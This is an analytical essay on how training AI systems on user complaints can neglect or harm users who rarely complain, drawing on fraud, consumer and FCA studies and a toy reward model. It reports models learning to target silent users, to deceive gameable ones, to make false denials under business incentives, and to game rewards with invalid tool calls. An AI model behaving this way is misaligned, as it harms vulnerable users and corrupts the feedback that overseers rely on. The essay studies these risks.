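# Training AI systems on complaints when some users rarely complain

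## How complaints become a training signal, and what goes missing

Users of AI systems that deal with the public, such as chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents, produce complaint signals when they complain, request a refund, file an appeal, give a low rating or press the thumbs-down button. Companies use these signals to decide whether a system works and, increasingly, to train its next version, but the signals come only from the people who reacted.

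Suppose a shop trains its customer-service system to keep complaints low, and the system wrongly refuses two customers a $40 refund. One writes back angrily, demands a human and leaves a one-star rating. The other assumes the rules don't allow a refund and closes the window. The shop's measure counts only the first conversation as a failure. After thousands of such conversations, the system should get better at avoiding whatever makes people angry. The effect on quiet customers is harder to predict. The system might fail to improve for them, or it might learn that refusing them rarely leads to a complaint.

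The software company Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each "resolution" by its customer-service agent, Fin. According to Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a customer who replies "Ok thanks" produces a confirmed resolution, while one who leaves after Fin's answer without asking for more help produces an "assumed resolution". Intercom charges the same for both. A frustrated customer's departure also counts, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a human. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, Fin resolves almost two million issues a week, so how the company interprets silence matters a great deal.

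### How reactions reach the model

The most direct way to train on complaints is to turn users' reactions into the reward, the number that training tries to raise. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop that collects live sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases it, all in about five hours. The rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages, one of their measures of success, fell by 3.13%. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why training on user feedback appeals to companies. The feedback is free, unlike paid annotators, happier users are good for business, and the feedback could help a model adapt to each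 person.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using scores from a second model, which learns from people's judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version for statisticians. Developers first train the language model to imitate good answers written by people. Then they show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. Developers commonly assume that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so A has a 50% chance of being preferred if the scores are equal and a 73% chance if its score is one point higher. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. They add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started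 with, because otherwise the language model tends to produce answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

Annotators in this scheme judge the pairs they receive, whereas users choose what to judge and usually give no feedback. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward model at Meta from the heart-shaped "love" reactions that users can attach to a chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. They labelled messages 1 if they had a heart and 0 if they didn't, and raised the share of messages with hearts in the training set to 10%. The model's predictions of love reactions became one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave these predictions the most weight drew 28% more love reactions.

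Users' reactions can also determine which conversations a model learns from. Fin announced custom models that would learn from resolved conversations, and in March 2026 VentureBeat reported that Intercom had trained one, Fin Apex 1.0, by reinforcement learning on "real resolution outcomes". That phrase could cover both confirmed and assumed resolutions. If assumed resolutions count, a conversation in which a customer was wrongly refused and didn't complain becomes an example of good service. Fin advertises an 8.6% gain in confirmed resolutions for the successor model, so the company does at least separate the two kinds when it reports results.

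Companies also use users' reactions to choose which version of a model to release, so reactions can affect which model users get even if it never trained on them. *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin* (Patel, 2025) describes a new component for finding help documents. It was trained on labels that came from Fin's own use of documents and another model's scores for them. It was then evaluated mainly by resolution rate in A/B tests, in which some customers get the old version and others get the new one. OpenAI likewise reports that Intercom's live tests compared resolution rates and customer satisfaction across GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Han and colleagues predict the reaction before release. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, their reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions among real users. They recommend using the score, alongside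 other checks, to block releases that would lower it.

A company that keeps releasing whichever version draws the fewest complaints is optimizing on complaints, only more slowly than Cursor does. (The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had done well in A/B tests.)

### From harm to complaint

Take a user whom the system has harmed, by a wrong refusal, say, or false information. Four more things have to happen before the company has a complaint signal. The user must notice that something is wrong. They must blame the system, and not themselves or the airline. They must decide to speak. And the complaint must get through to the record that the company actually uses. The user's complaint propensity, c, is the probability that a harm ends in a complaint signal:

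c = d × b × s × g

Here d, the detection probability, is the chance that the user notices; b is the chance that a user who notices blames the system; s is the chance that a user who blames the system decides to complain; and g is the chance that the complaint gets through. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the formula holds even if the steps influence each other.

Any of the four can fail on its own. In one setting that Williams and colleagues simulate, a chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. If the chatbot claims success, d is close to zero when the user gives feedback, even if that user would readily complain on discovering the problem at the airport. A user can also complain without the complaint being counted. A post on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*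 (2026), points out that the refund for assumed resolutions applies only to customers who return to the same thread. Someone who emails the support desk three days later has noticed the failure, blamed the chatbot and complained, but the original conversation is still recorded as resolved.

Because the factors multiply, small differences between people turn into large ones. A user who gets through each of the four steps with probability 80% has a c of about 41%. At 60% per step, c is about 13%, less than a third of that. A silent user is anyone with a low c, whatever the reason, and we can't tell from the log whether they never noticed a problem or noticed and dismissed it.

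A complaint count also can't distinguish users who were harmed but stayed silent from users who were served well. Leaving aside complaints from people the system did not harm, a group's complaint rate is its rate of harm times the share of harmed people who complain. If the system harms 2% of one group and 40% of those harmed complain, complaints come from 0.8% of the group. If it harms 16% of another group and only 5% of those harmed complain, the complaint rate is also 0.8%. The two groups look equally well served on a dashboard, although the system harms the second group eight times as often.

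### Three ways for data to go missing

The statistical vocabulary for missing data goes back to Rubin (1976), who worked out in *Inference and Missing Data* when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Textbooks now use three categories that grew out of Rubin's work. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates them with a weighing scale that may fail because its battery runs out, because it stands on a soft surface, or because the object on it is heavy. In complaint data, the missing value is the verdict, good or bad, that the silent user would have given.

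Verdicts are *missing completely at random* if each has the same chance of going missing. For example, a server fault might destroy one feedback form in twenty, regardless of who sent it or what it said. The company loses some precision but is otherwise no worse off.

*Missing at random* is a confusing name for a milder condition, in which the chance that a rating is missing varies only with things the company has on record. For example, phone users may rate less often because the rating button is harder to find on a phone than on a computer, while happy and unhappy users of the same device are equally likely to press it. The company knows which device each person used, so it can average the ratings for each device and weight each average by that device's share of all conversations.

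*Missing not at random* means that the chance that a user's verdict is missing depends on the verdict itself, even after accounting for everything on record. A customer whom the system talked out of a valid claim may be less likely to rate the chat than one whose claim it paid. If the two customers look the same in every field of the log, weighting by those fields can't correct for this difference. Complaint data nearly always have this problem to some degree, since whether people react depends largely on how the interaction went.

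### What companies do with silence

A company can count silence as satisfaction, drop it from the data, or estimate what the silent users would have said, and this choice can greatly change the result.

Fin's assumed resolutions count silence as satisfaction, and so does any reward for few complaints, since a conversation without a complaint receives the full reward. Jovanović's *The AI resolution rate gap* shows how much this can matter, using 29,003 conversations handled by Outlearn, a competitor of Intercom. Outlearn's AI agent closed 46% of them without a human, and another 48% ended with the visitor leaving or going quiet. Counting those as successes raises the resolution rate to 94%. Outlearn has a commercial interest in making its rivals' numbers look inflated, and its own 46% doesn't record customers' verdicts either, because the agent closed those conversations. Still, the arithmetic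 is correct, and the resolution rate in that log depends more on how silence is interpreted than on anything else.

If the company ignores silence and averages only the ratings it has, it can still overestimate how well the system serves some users. Suppose half of a group's interactions go well, and its users rate 5% of the good interactions and 0.5% of the bad ones, always honestly. Out of 2,000 interactions, the 1,000 good ones yield 50 positive ratings and the 1,000 bad ones yield 5 negative ratings. So 50 of the 55 ratings, or 91%, are positive, although only half the interactions went well.

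Collecting more ratings would not correct this bias. With two million interactions, the company would have 50,000 positive ratings and 5,000 negative ones, still 91% positive but with a smaller margin of error. The ratio of positive to negative ratings equals the true ratio of good to bad interactions (here 1 to 1) multiplied by how many times more often users rate good interactions than bad ones (here ten). The company could not detect the bias from the ratings alone, because a much better system, with 91% good interactions and users who rate 2.75% of everything, would produce the same 50 positive and 5 negative ratings.

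Counting silence as satisfaction gives those 2,000 interactions a success rate of 99.75%. Labelling everything without a positive rating as 0, as Han and colleagues do for messages without a heart, gives 2.5%. Their label suits their purpose, which is to predict hearts, not quality. But they noticed that the model sometimes penalized valid refusals, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse.

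Ratings can also make a system look worse than it is. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) assumes that dissatisfied users are the ones who speak up, and cites a deployed system whose ratings were 34% positive when a statistical estimate put its quality at 83%. By the arithmetic above, its users would have had to rate bad interactions about nine times as often as good ones. If a company has some users who speak up when dissatisfied and others who rarely complain, the group it serves worst could give it the best ratings.

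Dropping data can change what a model does as well as what the company believes about it. Cursor's team at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, a garbled request to read a file or run a command. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The data went missing because of Cursor's own pipeline, not because users stayed quiet, but the same incentive exists if training drops conversations without feedback. Any behavior that makes a disappointed user leave quietly instead of complaining will then look like an improvement.

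The remaining option is to estimate what silent users experienced. Zendesk, another customer-service company, waits for 72 hours of inactivity and, if the customer has given no feedback, has an AI model evaluate the conversation before it counts as resolved. This is better than assuming the customer was satisfied, but the evaluation checks whether the response was relevant, and a wrongful refusal can be relevant to a refund request. Morandi and Viswanathan instead use a statistical estimate, based on assumptions about how often people with good and bad experiences respond. In the example of the 2,000 interactions, an analyst who knew both response rates could divide 50 by 0.05 and 5 by 0.005, get 1,000 each time, and recover the true share of one half. But the ratings don't reveal those rates, so the analyst would need another source for them.

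### Neglect and targeting

A system trained on such data can fail silent users in two ways. The first is neglect, where the system does not improve for them because few of their problems reach the training data. Removing 100 errors among users who complain about 40% of errors eliminates 40 complaints, while removing 100 errors among users who complain about 5% eliminates only five. Any process that follows complaint counts, whether an algorithm or a team of engineers with a backlog, will favor the first group, so a gap can open even if the system gets no worse for silent users.

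Targeting means treating users with certain features worse because doing so raises the training reward. The "because" refers to what training has reinforced and doesn't imply that anyone intended it. Targeting requires a conditional policy, which lets the system vary its behavior based on given or inferred information about the user, drawn for example from their spelling, politeness or past orders. A pooled policy treats everyone alike, so it cannot single anyone out, though its behavior may still drift toward what vocal users want. Targeting also requires some gain from treating a user badly, such as the $40 that the shop keeps. If the reward includes that gain and subtracts only the complaints that arrive, refusing a silent user can raise the reward when refusing a vocal user would not. There is a proof of this under simple assumptions.

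A gap in service between silent and vocal users is therefore weak evidence of targeting, since neglect also produces one. Comparing the silent users' service before and after training helps distinguish the two. If it stayed the same while everyone else's improved, neglect is enough to explain the gap. If it got worse in cases where the information available to the system gave some clue to who they were, targeting is a serious possibility.

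Silence and vulnerability often occur together, but they are different. Vulnerable users are more likely to be harmed, or suffer more from the same event, and some of them do complain. A pensioner who needs $12 may write three letters about it, while a wealthy customer may stay silent because the sum isn't worth the effort. Someone who struggles with the language may be both vulnerable and silent, because they misread the system's answer and then can't understand the complaint form.

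Williams and colleagues also describe gameable users, who can be led by harmful means to give positive feedback. Unlike users who stay silent, they may give feedback often. A lonely person who gives a chatbot a thumbs-up for encouraging a bad habit may rate every conversation, and those ratings enter the training data and reward the harmful behavior.

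## Who complains and who stays silent

The number of complaints depends on both how often a company harms people and how readily those people complain. Finding the users who stay silent therefore requires a count of the people harmed that doesn't rely on complaints. Researchers have rarely had such a count, and some of their disagreements about who complains come from the substitutes they used.

People often stay silent even when a company tells them it won't pay. Insurers that sell plans on HealthCare.gov, the US government's marketplace for individual health insurance, denied about 85 million claims for in-network care in 2024. According to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, or about 0.3%. This rate doesn't measure how likely harmed patients are to complain,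 because many of the denials harmed nobody. Some claims were duplicates or lacked information, and sometimes the insurer paid a new claim for the same care. In a 2023 KFF survey, one in ten insured adults who had had a problem with their insurance in the past year had filed a formal appeal. Only 34% of people with marketplace plans knew they had the right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The insurers report only totals, without patients' income, age or race, so we can't tell from their figures who stayed silent.

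### Frauds with a list of victims

*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018; published in *Marketing Science* in 2020) matched the customer databases of nine fraudulent companies with complaints about them in a national database, so it could also count the customers who had no complaint there. Raval worked at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and had access to both sets of records. All nine companies had faced legal action. Most of the complaints had gone to government agencies or to the Better Business Bureaus, private organizations that take complaints about businesses. The national database doesn't include complaints that customers made only to the company that cheated them.

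| Case | Business | Victims | Average loss | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | Not disclosed | 12,311,307 | $40–90 | 0.35 |
| Ideal | Payday loan applications | 2,010,169 | $30–40 | 0.70 |
| SimplePure | Dietary supplements | 681,124 | $90 | 0.95 |
| WinFixer | Computer security | 304,493 | $60 | 3.5 |
| Platinum | Payday loan applications | 69,576 | $110 | 7.3 |
| AdvStrategy | Business opportunity | 11,361 | $2,200 | 28.3 |
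| Guidance | Business coaching | 6,696 | $1,600–8,000 | 28.8 |
| PHLG | Money transfers for impostor scams | 2,641 | $500 | 109.4 |
| MoneyNow | Business opportunity | 1,801 | $2,800 | 143.8 |

In the largest case, about one victim in 2,900 complained. People complained far more often when they had lost thousands of dollars, but even in the MoneyNow case, about six victims in seven did not complain.

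In zip codes where most residents are Black, Platinum had 2.85 times as many victims per head as the national average, but only 1.42 times as many complaints. These areas therefore produced about half as many complaints per victim as the country as a whole, and a regulator who saw only the complaints would have underestimated how much worse the problem was there.

Areas differ in many ways besides race, so Raval fitted a statistical model to the complaint rates and victim rates of 28,604 zip codes at once. In this model every trait of an area, such as its median income or the Black share of its population, has one coefficient for its effect on the complaint rate, β_C, and another for its effect on the victim rate, β_V. If the trait changes by an amount Δ while the others stay the same, the number of complaints per victim changes by a factor of

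e^((β_C − β_V)Δ)

A trait that raises both rates equally leaves this ratio where it was. What remains is the difference in how readily victims complain.

As the Black share of an area goes from 0 to 100%, complaints per victim fall by 61%. If 10 in every 1,000 victims complain in an area with no Black residents, about 4 in 1,000 would complain in an all-Black area with the same income, education, age profile and so on. For the same change in the Hispanic share, complaints per victim fall by 43%. Income has a smaller effect. Doubling an area's median income raises complaints per victim by 31%. The estimates for education and age are small, and Raval could not distinguish them from zero.

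The pattern holds fairly well across very different frauds. When Raval estimated each case separately, complaints per victim fell as the Black share rose in all nine, by 49% to 88% in eight of them, and the effect was statistically significant in six. As the Hispanic share rose, they fell in seven cases, five of them significantly, and rose in two, neither significantly. The smallest fall for the Black share was in PHLG, at a statistically insignificant 18%. PHLG is also unusual because about 90% of the complaints went to Western Union or MoneyGram, the companies that had carried the payments. One case with 289 complaints is weak evidence, but pressing a thumbs-down button is more like complaining to Western Union than like writing to the FTC, so the gap in AI companies' data could be smaller than 61%.

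Raval also knew only where victims and complainants lived, not their race. The 61% compares areas, and it doesn't follow that a Black victim is 61% less likely to complain than a white victim on the same street. Perhaps everyone in a heavily Black area complains less, whatever their own race. A company that assumed the result held for individuals, and adjusted its data by each user's race, could end up correcting for the wrong thing. (Raval's own correction gives more weight to complaints from areas that complain little.)

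### Not knowing, or not expecting anything to happen

A victim may stay silent because they never noticed the fraud, don't know where to complain, or don't think complaining would help. The first two are problems of information that clearer notices or a more visible complaint button might fix, but the third is harder to fix.

To test the information explanation, Raval compared the five frauds with average losses of $30 to $110 with the three in which victims typically lost more than $2,000. A $35 charge on a bank statement is easy to overlook, but someone who has paid $2,800 for a business that never materialized knows about the loss and has good reason to find out where to complain. If information explained the gap in complaints, the gap should therefore be smaller for the large losses. For the Black share, the gap was larger, with complaints per victim falling by 80% for the large losses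 and 52% for the small ones. For the Hispanic share, the fall was 47% for the large losses and 76% for the small ones, so information may explain part of that gap, but a large gap remained.

Raval favors social trust as the explanation. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, 39% of non-Hispanic white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. Distrust of government fits the data less well. Black and Hispanic respondents trusted government administrators slightly more than white respondents did, and the gap also appears in complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus. In the Ideal case, which had plenty of complaints to both government agencies and the Bureaus, complaints per victim fell as the Black share rose, by 70% for the agencies and 63% for the Bureaus.

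Language barriers and fear of immigration enforcement don't seem to explain the Hispanic gap either. If they did, the gap should be larger where more residents are foreign-born, but the estimates show the opposite. As the Hispanic share rose from 0 to 100%, complaints per victim fell by 57% where a tenth of residents were foreign-born and rose by 52% where half were. These estimates are imprecise because Hispanic and foreign-born populations tend to live in the same places.

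This is mostly an argument by elimination, and Raval describes the evidence for social trust as limited. Nobody asked the victims why they had stayed silent. All three large-loss frauds involved business ventures, and people who pay for business coaching may differ from people who order diet pills in more than the size of their loss. Still, the loss test is reasonable, and it suggests that differences in information explain at most part of the gap in complaint rates. If so, a more prominent complaint button would bring in more complaints without making them much more representative.

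### Complaint counts without victims

An earlier study seems to contradict Raval. Garrett and Toumanoff (2010) matched more than 24,000 complaints, filed over thirteen years, with census data on the areas they came from. They found no strong link between complaining to a Better Business Bureau and education, age or minority status, although people with lower incomes and people in rural areas complained less. *Unhappy customers*, the publisher's summary of the study, presents this as refuting an old stereotype about disadvantaged consumers.

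But Garrett and Toumanoff had no count of victims, and when people suffer more harm and report less of it, the two differences can cancel out in the complaint count. Without victim counts, Raval's data show nearly the same thing as theirs. Among all fraud-related complaints in the national database in 2015, areas that were almost entirely Black had a complaint rate only about 10% higher than areas that were 10% Black, so an analyst with only this data would conclude that race has little to do with complaining. Yet in four of Raval's nine cases, majority-Black areas had between 50% and 185% more victims per head than the national average.

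The links that Garrett and Toumanoff did find have the same problem. Their result for income agrees with Raval's, but their result for rural areas does not. Raval found that, other things being equal, fully urban areas had 31% *fewer* complaints per victim than fully rural ones. The rural consumers in Garrett and Toumanoff's data may have sent in fewer complaints because they had fewer bad dealings with businesses.

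Analysts can partly account for differences in what people have to complain about by adjusting for what they buy. Banking Exchange's *Surprises in CFPB’s complaint database* describes how the accounting firm Deloitte did this with complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Areas with wealthier or older residents complained more, and the income difference remained when Deloitte looked only at mortgage complaints in areas where many people have mortgages. That makes it unlikely that wealthier people complain more just because they own more financial products. It doesn't rule out differences in how lenders treated them, because knowing that people have mortgages doesn't tell us whether their lenders wronged them.

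Without a count of victims, the total harm is uncertain. The Washington Times (2026) cites an FTC estimate that, allowing for unreported cases, fraud costs older Americans between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion.

### Problems that buyers don't notice

Raval's lists show who was a victim, but not which victims realized it. In *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases*, Best and Andreasen (1977) looked at noticing and complaining separately. In early 1975 their interviewers telephoned 2,419 households in 34 cities and asked about 34 kinds of purchase, from groceries to car repairs and legal services. They asked whether each purchase had been satisfactory, what was wrong with it or how it could have been better, and what the household had done about it.

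Best and Andreasen sorted the households into four groups by income, education and occupation. The lowest group reported problems other than price with 15.8% of purchases and complained about 38.4% of those problems. The highest group reported problems with 21.6% of purchases and complained about 45.8% of them. Multiplying these rates gives 60.7 complaints per 1,000 purchases for the lowest group and 98.9 for the highest. The highest group thus complained 1.63 times as often, mostly because it reported 1.37 times as many problems per purchase. It was also 1.19 times as likely to complain about a problem it had noticed.

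Race also made a difference at the first step, at least among better-off households. In the highest group, Black respondents reported problems with 15.4% of purchases and white respondents with 21.8%, though the survey included only 46 Black households at that level.

Could the poorer households simply have bought better things? Best and Andreasen thought this hard to believe, since people with less money tend to buy cheaper goods with more defects. In that case the survey understates how many problems poorer buyers missed. But this is an assumption, and it stands in for a count that they didn't have. Another of their results supports it to some extent. Households that talked about consumer issues at home reported more problems. In the upper-middle group, those who had discussed none of five topics, such as food labels and the quality of car servicing, reported problems with 11% of purchases,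 and those who had discussed all five reported 21%. Talking about food labels doesn't break a vacuum cleaner, so part of this difference is presumably attention. (Then again, a household with an unreliable car may start talking about car repairs.)

*Complaint as a Problem Solving Mechanism* (1978) criticized the interviews because the interviewers came from an activist consumer group, had little training, and probed so hard that very minor defects seemed important. The probing may also have widened the gap between status groups. About half of the problems other than price came up only when the interviewer asked how a purchase could have been better, and an educated respondent may find it easier to think of an answer. The direction of the result is plausible, but its exact size deserves little weight.

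Households complained to sellers more often about obvious faults than about matters of judgment. When something had broken or the wrong item had arrived, and the household raised the problem without that extra question, it complained 66% of the time. For faults of design, workmanship or durability, the figure was 42%. AI systems have both kinds of fault. Anyone can see that a chatbot has crashed, but recognizing mediocre advice takes some knowledge, which people who ask for advice often lack. Because a thumbs-down button takes almost no effort to press, it may help people who have noticed a problem, but not those who haven't.

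Among households that complained, status made no significant difference to the outcome. In each of the four groups, about 60% to 65% of complaints ended to the household's satisfaction. A complaints desk can therefore treat all complainants equally and still give poorer households fewer remedies, because they complain less often.

### Cold apartments in New York

Another way to replace the missing count is to predict where the problems are. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, did this for heat and hot water problems in New York, which residents report to the city through a service called 311. They trained a model that used a building's age, size, value, boiler and ownership to predict whether the city would find a heating violation there. Then they compared its predictions for the winter of 2016–17 with the complaints from 140,000 residential buildings whose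 owners lived elsewhere.

In 19,317 buildings (13.8%), the model predicted a violation but nobody complained. In 7,498 (5.4%), somebody complained although the model had predicted no violation. The first group was in neighborhoods with lower rents and incomes, higher unemployment, more minority residents and more people with limited English. Older people were more common around the second group, which fits Deloitte's result.

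The weak point is the prediction, which was right about 75% of the time. The model flagged 24% of the buildings, although the city had issued heating violations to only 5% of them between 2013 and 2016. Many tenants in the "silent" buildings may have said nothing because their radiators worked. The predictions aren't worthless, since 43% of the flagged buildings drew a complaint and only 7% of the others did. There could also be an error in the other direction. If inspectors go mainly where tenants complain, they miss violations in quiet buildings, and the model learns to expect too few problems there. So the study is decent evidence that some neighborhoods under-report, and poor evidence of how much. (Duplicate reports of the same incident offer a way to estimate silence without predicting the problem first.)

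### Vulnerable customers in the UK

Income and race are only rough guides to vulnerability. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, asks about it more directly. It counts people as vulnerable if they are especially susceptible to harm because of circumstances such as poor health, a recent bereavement, little money to fall back on or weak digital skills. The FCA estimates that 49% of UK adults are vulnerable. In its *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), 7% of vulnerable adults said that a financial product didn't work as they had expected when they took it out, compared with 5% of other adults.

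A separate survey of 1,500 people found a larger difference. According to the FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms* (2025), 44% of vulnerable customers reported a negative experience with a financial firm, compared with 33% of others. The FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024), which describes the survey in detail, adds that people with several kinds of vulnerability reported more negative experiences than people with one.

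The worse-off group reports more problems here, which seems to be the opposite of what Best and Andreasen found. But people report only the harms they notice, and vulnerable customers may suffer so many more harms that they report more even if they notice a smaller share of them. The groups also differ. A bereavement makes someone vulnerable by the FCA's definition and brings many dealings with banks, whatever the person's income or education. Still, the figures show that many vulnerable people know when a firm has served them badly.

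Most people who noticed a problem didn't complain. The share who did ranged from 13% for mortgages to 37% for pensions that people had recently drawn on. These differences are large enough to change which products look worst. In 2024, 23% of people with investments had a problem, compared with 16% of people with insurance. But only 4% of all investors complained, compared with 5% of all insurance customers, so a ranking by complaints would make insurance look worse.

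When the FCA asked people why they hadn't complained, the most common answer for nearly every product was that there was no point because nothing would happen. Between 40% and 60% gave this reason, depending on the product. Between 23% and 43% thought the matter too trivial, and only 6% to 17% didn't know how to complain. This fits Raval's view that information is a small part of the explanation. It is not unreasonable to expect little from complaining, since in 57% of cases people who complained or tried to complain found it difficult or could not do it at all, and 77% of the insurance customers who did complain rated the handling 6 out of 10 or lower.

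These complaint rates and reasons are broken down by product, so they don't show whether vulnerable customers who have a problem are less likely to complain than other customers. Low trust may make them less likely to, since someone who distrusts a firm has less reason to expect it to act on a complaint. Only 14% of people with low financial capability agreed that most financial firms are honest and transparent with them, compared with 36% of all adults. But this is a guess about behavior based on an attitude, and distrust could also make people quicker to object.

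Surveys can miss the same people that complaint records miss. The FCA acknowledges that its sample under-represents adults who rarely or never use the internet, half of whom were 75 or older in 2022. Firms often don't know which of their customers are vulnerable. In the smaller survey, only 42% of vulnerable customers had told a firm about their circumstances. Others kept quiet out of embarrassment (37%) or for fear of getting a worse deal (23%). Customers who don't disclose their circumstances may still complain, but firms can't compare complaint rates between groups they can't tell apart, so they have more trouble detecting who stays silent. In the survey of 725 firms behind the FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025), 79% said they frequently used complaints data to monitor how customers were faring, while 49% used feedback directly from vulnerable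 customers.

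## When optimization turns silence into worse treatment

A company that judges its service by complaints will overlook much of what happens to customers who rarely complain. A system trained on those complaints may also start to treat those customers worse, depending on what else its reward includes.

A toy model makes this easier to see. It is a made-up illustration, not a published result or a description of any company's system. Suppose a harmful act, such as refusing a valid refund, adds B to the training reward, and each complaint that follows subtracts L. A harmed user complains with probability c, so on average the act changes the reward by

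B − cL

This is positive whenever c is below B/L, so training will favor the act. For users with a higher c, the loss from complaints exceeds the gain from the act, so training will discourage the act.

Suppose B is 1 and L is 5, so the threshold is 0.2. If B is a $40 refund, the company treats each complaint as a $200 loss. Of 1,000 customers entitled to a refund, 900 are vocal and complain with probability 0.5 if the system refuses them. The other 100 are silent and complain with probability 0.02. Refusing a vocal customer changes the reward by 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5, and refusing a silent one changes it by 1 − 0.02 × 5 = +0.9.

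| What the system does | Customers refused | Expected complaints | Change in total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses everyone | 1,000 | 452 | −1,260 |
| Refuses only the silent customers | 100 | 2 | +90 |

A pooled policy must treat all 1,000 customers alike. Refusing them all would lose 1.26 per customer on average, so the policy refuses nobody. The vocal customers' readiness to complain therefore protects the silent ones. A conditional policy can refuse only the silent customers, which earns more than paying everyone.

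The company might even mistake this for an improvement. Suppose an older version of the system wrongly refused ten of the 1,000 customers at random, nine of them vocal and one silent. That version would draw four or five complaints, while the conditional policy wrongly refuses ten times as many people and draws about two.

Vocal customers protect silent ones only when there are enough of them. If more than 62.5% of the customers were silent, the average c would fall below 0.2 and a pooled policy would refuse everyone, while a conditional policy would still pay the vocal ones. So a system that adapts to its users is worse for silent users when the silent share is below 62.5%, and better for vocal users when it is above.

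Real complaint rates can be far below 0.2. At the rates in Raval's nine fraud cases, the fraud would remain worthwhile until each complaint cost the fraudster between seven and 2,900 times the gain from each victim, depending on the case. Customers probably complain more readily to a chatbot, though.

### What targeting requires

The conditional policy in the example singles out silent customers because refusing them raises the reward, the system can roughly identify them, nothing prevents it from using that information, and it tries refusing them during training. If any one of these conditions were missing, the targeting would not develop.

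Even a rough sign of who stays silent is enough, because refusing a group of similar-looking customers raises the reward whenever their average c is below B/L. Suppose 60 of the 100 silent customers write short, apologetic messages, but only 27 of the 900 vocal customers do. These 87 customers have an average c of about 0.17, and refusing all of them adds 13.5 to the reward. If 90 vocal customers write that way, the average rises to about 0.31 and refusing the group lowers the reward.

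With these numbers, the clue must be at least 15 times as common among silent customers as among vocal ones, and writing style is unlikely to differ that much between the two groups. But if a complaint costs 3 instead of 5, a clue about five times as common is enough, even though a pooled policy would still pay everyone.

How well companies can predict silence is unclear. Insurance Journal (2016), reporting a warning from Missouri's insurance director, wrote that insurers could use "Big Data" to predict how likely a consumer was to ask questions or complain. It gave no figure for how accurate such predictions were. A customer-service system has the customer's own words to go on, and perhaps a record of earlier complaints. A model trained on the judgments of paid annotators usually has much less. As Williams and colleagues point out, it generally has no information about the annotator who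 will judge its answer, so it can learn to exploit weaknesses that annotators share but not those of a particular person. (This changes if the annotators chat with the model themselves.)

Even if a company can predict which customers won't complain, the law may forbid it to use the prediction. US insurance regulators faced this question when insurers began to adjust premiums according to how customers were likely to react, which is known as price optimization. The *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, lists four practices as inconsistent with laws against unfairly discriminatory rates. One is basing rates on "a policyholder's propensity to ask questions or file complaints", and another is basing them on a customer's propensity to shop around.

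The NAIC paper recommends that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same coverage, apart from temporary differences while rates change. In the toy model, this requires a pooled policy among customers who cost the insurer the same. According to Consumer Reports (2020), about 18 states and Washington DC acted against price optimization from 2014 onward. The regulators treated a customer's tendency to complain as something a company might exploit. None of this is evidence that insurers had charged quiet customers more, and rules about premiums don't govern how a chatbot handles refunds.

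Finally, the harmful act must occur during training, since training can only reinforce what the system sometimes does. This requirement may not be hard to meet. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training kept it from behaving badly in nearly all of their settings, and their method found new behavior only through random variation in the model's answers. Harmful behavior still emerged within a few rounds of training, and in one experiment the model learned to single out gameable users who made up only 2% of the population.

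Some newer models make false claims to customers without any such training. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in eight areas, including airline refunds, security deposits and health insurance claims. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to. They scored only cases where it answered correctly, so that ignorance could not explain a false denial. They then gave the model a private business objective that favored denying the customer's claim, without telling it to lie. Some models rarely made false claims, while others did so in several areas. The simulated customers also differed in how much they trusted the agent. The more trusting ones were less likely to check its answers, so their detection probability, d, was lower.

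The same researchers trained models on rewards that favored the business. None of these rewards raised the rate of lying by more than chance could explain, and training for honesty lowered it. This is good evidence against assuming that any reward for withholding money will quickly teach a model to lie. It is weaker evidence about targeting, because a model can refuse a refund without lying, and it can become more selective about whom it deceives without changing how often it lies.

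### When complaints are the only term in the reward

If the reward counts only complaints, B is zero. In the refund example, wrongly refusing a vocal customer would then lower the reward by 2.5, and wrongly refusing a silent one would lower it by 0.1. Training therefore creates no incentive to refuse anyone, but the incentive to correct a wrongful refusal is 25 times as strong for a vocal customer, which leads to neglect of silent customers.

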